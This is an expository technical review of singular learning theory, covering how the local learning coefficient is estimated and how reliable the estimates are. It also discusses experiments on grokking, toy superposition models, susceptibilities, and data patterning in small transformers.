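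With ε = 0.00001 and n = 10,000, however, n times the loss rises by only 1 as a moves along the hyperbola from 1 to about 3.5, or down to about 0.29. The posterior is still spread along the curve, and gradient descent moves along it about 100,000 times more slowly than across it. The isolated minimum begins to determine the free energy only when n is well above 1/ε. If weight decay represents a fixed Gaussian prior, n never reaches that range, because the prior does not grow with the data and ε therefore shrinks like 1/n. The free energy then continues to grow as ½ log n.

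Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, describes a wider version of this example. In a two-layer linear network with 100 hidden units, ten inputs and a fixed output layer, the Hessian for the 1,000 first-layer weights has 990 zero eigenvalues. Weight decay raises all of them to the same small positive value, which depends on the strength of the penalty. The loss is then formally nondegenerate but still almost flat in 990 directions.

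### Training loss and population loss

Cooper's theorems concern the training loss at a fixed n, whereas λ in Watanabe's theorems is a property of the population loss. The two losses can have quite different minima. For example, when a polynomial with ten coefficients is fitted to five points, the training loss is zero on a five-dimensional plane of coefficients. The population loss has a single nondegenerate minimum with λ = 5, because enough data would determine every coefficient.

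A training loss can therefore be flat for two reasons. There may be too few examples to determine the weights in some directions, in which case the flatness disappears as more data is added. The model may also be redundant, as in the two-weight network, where no amount of data can determine more than the product ab. Of the two, only redundancy lowers λ below d/2.

The difference is large for overparameterized networks. Where the Jacobian has full rank, the zero-loss set has codimension n, the size of the data set, so the volume exponent of the training loss is n/2 for every architecture and task. The exponent therefore does not depend on what the network has learned.

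Watanabe's theorems for large samples do not bound the error when a network has more parameters than training examples. The learning coefficient may still be a good guide in that case, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments. *The Loss Kernel* (2025), which builds an interpretability tool from the training loss, likewise leaves the connection to the population loss as a conjecture.

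Murfet said that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as still a central open question. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there was little prior reason to expect gradient methods to be biased toward singular solutions, although growing experimental evidence suggests that they are.

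### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the LLC by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights wander near a trained solution w*. The weights follow the probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n,

where the second term pulls them back toward w*. The estimate is

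λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)).

We can see why this gives λ by leaving out the pull and the noise in the data, so that the rise in loss is K. With t = nβ and Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tK(w)) dw, the average of tK over the samples is −t Z′(t)/Z(t). As shown earlier, Z shrinks like t^(−1/2) for a quadratic direction and like t^(−1/4) for a quartic one, so the averages are 1/2 and 1/4. A perfectly flat direction contributes nothing. Contributions from separate directions add, so x² + y⁴ gives 3/4, which is its λ.

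A multiplicity above 1 biases the estimate of the learning coefficient downward, and the bias shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. For (ab)² with both weights between −1 and 1, a million examples give an estimate of about 0.42 instead of the true 0.5.

The noise in the data explains the choice of β. In the earlier expression na² − √n a ξ_n for n times the excess training loss, typical samples have a of order 1/√(nβ). Multiplying by β makes the first term of order 1 and the noise term of order √β. As n grows, √β goes to zero, but slowly, and it is still 0.27 at a million examples.

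In a large network the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. Each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, moves downhill, adds the pull toward w* and adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size. The procedure discards the early steps, before the loss levels off, and averages the rest. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

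### How far to trust the estimates

Deep linear networks provide the main test of learning coefficient estimates, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact values. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, and gave about half of the weight matrices a random reduced rank. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range. They were just as accurate when they started from a minimum found by training instead of the parameter that generated the data.

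This is strong evidence that the method can count degenerate directions at scale, but the setting was favourable. The largest networks had a million examples with at least 500 outputs each. That gave several target values per parameter, so the networks were not overparameterized in Cooper's sense. With too little data, the estimator measures the wrong loss. For the ten-coefficient polynomial fitted to five points, it would return at most 5/2, which is half the value of λ.

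Aoyagi's formula also gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest coefficient found at any global minimum, whereas the estimates were made at randomly chosen global minima. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed this mismatch with a benchmark that generates minima with different known LLCs within one deep linear network. The most accurate of the five samplers it compared was a version of Langevin dynamics that adjusts the step for each parameter to the recent size of its gradient.

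Nobody had calculated the true λ for any deep nonlinear network when Furman and Lau (2024) reviewed the problem in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, so they could not check estimates against it. They instead compared two samplers on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. One used small batches, and the other used the full data set and corrected its own numerical errors. The two estimates agreed almost exactly for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This indicates that small batches change the estimate little, but both samplers could still miss the true λ in the same way. The Hessian offers a partial check, since λ is at least half its rank, but in a large network it is often unclear which small eigenvalues are really zero.

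The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. Lau and colleagues report these failures:

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step size | The samples do not spread out, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the run diverge |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Only computing time is lost |
| Pull γ | The weights may drift to a lower loss, giving a negative estimate | The samples reflect the pull more than the loss |

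The effect of γ is easy to calculate for a quadratic direction with curvature h. Its contribution falls from 1/2 to

½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ)),

so the estimator treats curvatures far below γ/(nβ) as flat. In the weight-decay example, with 10,000 examples and γ = 1, sampling from the penalized loss would give the direction of curvature 4ε a contribution of only 0.02. The estimate therefore describes the minimum at a particular resolution, which at realistic n may be more useful than the limiting value. But it also means that the number depends on γ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for one fixed trained network, and concludes that only estimates made with the same settings are comparable.

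Two theoretical gaps remain. First, Lau and colleagues proved that the average loss under the Gaussian pull matches the free energy of that modified problem, but they only conjecture that the coefficient in that free energy equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that are still unknown. Second, convergence proofs for the sampler typically require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this fails for a deep linear network with N ≥ 2 layers, whose loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. Experiments show that the sampler works near degenerate minima, but no theory yet explains why.

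In practice, researchers choose the settings by trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a search over the step size, γ and even nβ, which the theory would fix. It rejects settings for which the loss spiked or failed to level off, or for which independent runs settled at different values, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. For ResNet18, an image classifier whose λ is unknown, Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed and compared estimates between training runs that differed in a single factor, such as the learning rate. They did not interpret the estimates as absolute values.

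## What degeneracy shows about generalization and internal structure, 2023 to 2026

Watanabe's second theorem ties a low λ to a low prediction error. Lau and colleagues checked whether the two go together in a real network by training ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the settings of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum (the tendency of each step to continue the previous ones) all went with a lower estimated LLC and a higher test accuracy. Most runs brought the training loss to nearly zero, so the final loss did not distinguish them.

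This is a correlation, and the three comparisons are not independent, because all three changes make SGD's steps noisier. The noise could lower the LLC and raise the accuracy through separate mechanisms. The theorem is little help here, because ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images.

It is also unclear whether the runs differ in the exponent. In the volume law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ, the constant c depends on how wide the low-loss region is, and at a finite tolerance it can matter as much as λ. If ε is one millionth, doubling the width of the region in 1,000 directions raises log V by 693, while lowering λ by 50 raises it by 691. The estimator cannot fully separate the two effects because it treats directions with very small curvature as flat. A lower estimate means that the loss rises less when the sampler disturbs the weights, which can happen with or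 without a smaller exponent.

### Two explanations of grokking

Some networks fit their training data early, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this grokking. The usual example is modular addition, in which a network learns a + b modulo a prime p from some of the p² possible sums. Training accuracy is already perfect before the network improves on new sums, so the explanation has to involve something other than how well it fits the training data.

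*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the memorizing and generalizing solutions lie in different basins of nearly zero training loss, and that the generalizing basin has the lower λ. If two basins fit equally well, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ because of the log n term. The experiment used p = 53 and a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out sums improved, although the LLC was estimated only from training data. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed the LLC through this transition but then began to rise while the LLC kept falling, so the LLC was not simply tracking total curvature.

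The formulas in the same work support the proposal less than the measurements do. For a network of this size, they give a λ of at most 27,136 at the memorizing solution and 80,896 at the final solution. The two values are not comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, so the higher final value does not show that λ rises during grokking. The formula for the final solution assumes a generic network, whose only redundancy is that each hidden unit can be rescaled. A trained network that uses fewer distinct units would have a lower λ. The claim that λ falls therefore rests on the measured curves. The theory also does not predict when SGD will move from one basin to the other.

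*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, October 2026) offers a rival explanation. The team trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on half of the sums modulo 97. With a random split, the network grokked. They then changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a always fell on the same side. Over ten seeds, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low throughout. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together toward 70%.

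The split may matter because it changes how much a network can learn from the training set if it can learn that order is irrelevant. Under a random split, the training set contains at least one of a + b and b + a for about 75% of the pairs, compared with only 50% when the two are kept together. The random split therefore gives such a network 1.5 times as many distinct facts from the same number of examples.

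Tian and colleagues conclude that grokking happens when the region of weights with low training loss is poorly aligned with the region with low validation loss. In their account, the learning rate and weight decay affect only how training reaches the overlap. They test alignment indirectly, by counting how many combinations of these two settings end in memorization. This explains rather little, since any network that has memorized its data is by definition in the first region and outside the second. The experiment is more valuable than the conclusion because it provides a case for testing other theories, in which grokking ought to be absent. Three proposed indicators (spikes in the training loss, a characteristic set of frequencies inside the network, and the size of the training set) do not reliably predict this absence.

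The LLC was not among the three. The two accounts could both be right: λ could explain why training drifts toward the generalizing solution, and the data could determine whether training can reach it. If the LLC also decreased on the paired split, where the network never generalizes, that would be strong evidence against the basin account.

### From pentagon to hexagon

In the grokking experiment nobody knows the exact λ of either solution. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough for λ to be calculated. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Here the network must reproduce six inputs after squeezing them through two hidden dimensions:

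f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input, and at many critical points of the loss the arrows form a regular polygon. In the hexagon all six inputs have an arrow. In the pentagon five do, and the network ignores the sixth.

The model has 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together does not change WᵀW, so the hexagon has one flat direction and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also move without changing the loss, which adds three flat directions and gives λ = 14/2 = 7. The loss is 0.06874 at the pentagon and 0.04819 at the hexagon. By the free-energy formula without its bounded terms, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon where

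n × (difference in loss) = 1.5 log n.

The answer depends on the scale of the loss and on the prior. The published losses are average squared errors, but the probability model is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the log loss in the free-energy formula should be half as large. The hexagon has longer arrows, so the standard normal prior adds about 2.75 more to its free energy than to the pentagon's.

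| Loss used in the formula | Switch at n, without the prior term | Switch at n, with the prior term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at n = 601, using the full squared error with the prior term. They then drew samples from the posterior for ten data sets at each n, and the majority changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700, close to the prediction. But if the sampler used the probability model as they state it, the prediction should have been 1,317. The calculation also omits other bounded terms, such as those from curvature, and these would have to favor the hexagon by about 5.8 to bring 1,317 down to 650. The experiment confirms that the switch happens in the predicted direction and at roughly the predicted scale, but it is weaker evidence for the exact number.

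Both polygons are Morse–Bott critical points, degenerate only along their flat directions, so counting those directions gives λ exactly. The comparison therefore tests the tradeoff between fit and degeneracy, but not the finer part of Watanabe's theory that deals with minima such as x² + y⁴.

### Transitions during training

A Bayesian transition happens as n grows, but in a training run n is fixed and the number of steps grows. Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model by SGD on 1,000 examples, and found that the loss stayed level near critical points of the same family and dropped suddenly between them. In a typical run the arrows went from a square to a pentagon. The estimated LLC rose at each drop in the loss, whereas in the grokking experiment it fell. Both results fit the free-energy formula, because in the toy model the better fit outweighs the higher λ, while in grokking the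 training fit hardly changes.

None of the SGD runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though most posterior samples at n = 1,000 are hexagons. The distance between two regions doesn't affect how much posterior probability each has, but SGD has to move through parameter space to get from one to the other, and may not get there.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size n. Their free-energy calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two.

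Measuring λ during training is also difficult because λ is defined at a local minimum, and intermediate checkpoints are often not at one. For the most degenerate arrangements in the toy model, the estimator gave negative values, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. Adjusting the sampler corrected these values, but researchers cannot know in advance which setting each checkpoint will need. Chen and colleagues found that the estimates still ranked the critical points correctly. A sudden change in the estimates during training is therefore more reliable than the estimate at any one step.

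Jesse Hoogland and colleagues took this approach to a small language model, a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each (components that bring information from earlier in a text to the current position). They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, they matched changes in the LLC curve with the appearance of linguistic abilities, and used the curve to work out when certain circuits (groups of components that together carry out one computation) began to form.

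Such a match in timing suggests a link between degeneracy and structure, but it does not show which causes which. The LLC is a single number for the whole network, so it can indicate that something has changed but not where.

### Susceptibilities

Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, introduced a measurement for individual components. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, hold all the weights outside a component C at their trained values and let the weights of C wander, as in LLC estimation. Let φ be the resulting rise in the loss. Now replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with data of another kind, such as legal text. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ responds:

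χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0 = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The angle brackets denote an average over the sampled weights, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The second equality makes the method practical because it gives the response to new data from samples taken on the original data, with no retraining.

Suppose C has a single weight v, with loss ½av², and the new data change the curvature from a to a + hg. The average of φ is then a/(2nβ(a + hg)), and differentiating gives χ = −g/(2a(nβ)²). If the new data constrain the weight more tightly, g is positive and χ is negative. Baker and colleagues compute χ for single tokens (words or pieces of words) in their contexts, and subtract each component's average over all tokens. They interpret a negative result as a sign that the component helps to predict that token, and a positive one as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

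The idea comes from physics, where researchers can study the inside of a magnet by applying a field and measuring the response. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, demonstrate this on a simulated grid of spins divided by a wall with one small gap. They measured the covariance of one spin on the left with the total spin of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right, which revealed the wall. Near the critical temperature, the ratio fell toward 1 and the measurement no longer revealed the wall. Neural measurements have the same weakness because β and the other sampler settings act like temperature. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of these settings is poorly understood.

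They applied the method to the 3-million-parameter architecture that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. For each layer, they made a table of susceptibilities with a row for each sampled token and a column for each attention head. They then extracted the table's principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation. The largest component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and seems to reflect the division of text into words.

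The second principal component was far smaller, at 1.8% and 0.4%, but more informative. It separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, it raises the probability of "cat" the next time "the" appears. The separation held in all four networks, which were trained from different seeds. Earlier work had identified the circuit's heads, so the result validates the method rather than revealing a new structure.

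A sharper test is to predict the effect of changing the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* does this with a 15-million-parameter transformer that learns to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn the path rule more effectively from sparsely occupied grids. When retrained, the network learned the rule faster on data biased toward sparse grids and more slowly on data biased toward dense ones.

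### Choosing data to shape a network

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reverse the calculation by solving for the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network's structure. To first order, the structural change equals a matrix of susceptibilities times the data change, so the solution uses the pseudoinverse of that matrix.

The formation of the induction circuit depends on how much weight the loss gives to the tokens that the second principal component picks out. Removing those tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Multiplying their weight by four made it form earlier, often with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The first result is not very surprising, because training is unlikely to produce copying when predicting repetitions does not lower the loss.

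Their second experiment is more demanding and bears on the main safety argument for this research. Developers usually judge a network by its performance on the inputs they have. Two networks with the same loss on those inputs may have learned different rules, and may behave differently on new kinds of input. If internal structure determines which rule a network follows, measuring that structure could reveal a risk that the loss does not.

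Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "())(". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets. The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned, because only the second rule accepts them.

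Researchers used susceptibilities to look for training examples that would raise the local learning coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. They then generated more examples of each kind and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. The rules that the two solutions follow give the same answer on every added example.

| Training data | Effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
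| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets | Rises for the nesting rule, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More sequences whose bracket counts are nearly equal | Falls for both rules, more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the first modified dataset, every network learned the counting rule. With the second, more networks than before learned the nesting rule. Both shifts favored the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. Wang and Murfet had intended the second set of examples to raise the counting rule's LLC, but it did not. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order calculation.

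This is good evidence for the premise of the safety argument, since networks with perfect training accuracy do follow different rules. It is weaker evidence that λ explains which rule a network learns. That explanation assumes that SGD tends to find the solutions where the posterior concentrates. Wang and Murfet call this assumption a hypothesis, and it fails for the hexagon in the toy model. A simpler possible explanation is that the added examples make one rule harder to learn, so gradient descent reaches the other first.

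The experiment also does not show that one can detect an unknown difference from the networks' internal structure alone. Wang and Murfet knew which rule each network followed from its answers on the omitted sequences, and used this knowledge to compare the susceptibilities. A developer who already had such test inputs would need the method less. The theory gives no reason to expect the intended rule to have the lower λ, which is a practical form of Skalse's criticism.

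All these networks are tiny compared with current AI systems. Wang and Murfet cite a susceptibility study of Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters, in which half of the clusters of susceptibilities matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a larger model. The largest language model for which Baker and colleagues cite similar measurements has 70 million parameters. They give compute requirements for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and expect no major obstacle, but each component needs its own sampling run, so the total compute grows with the number of components examined.
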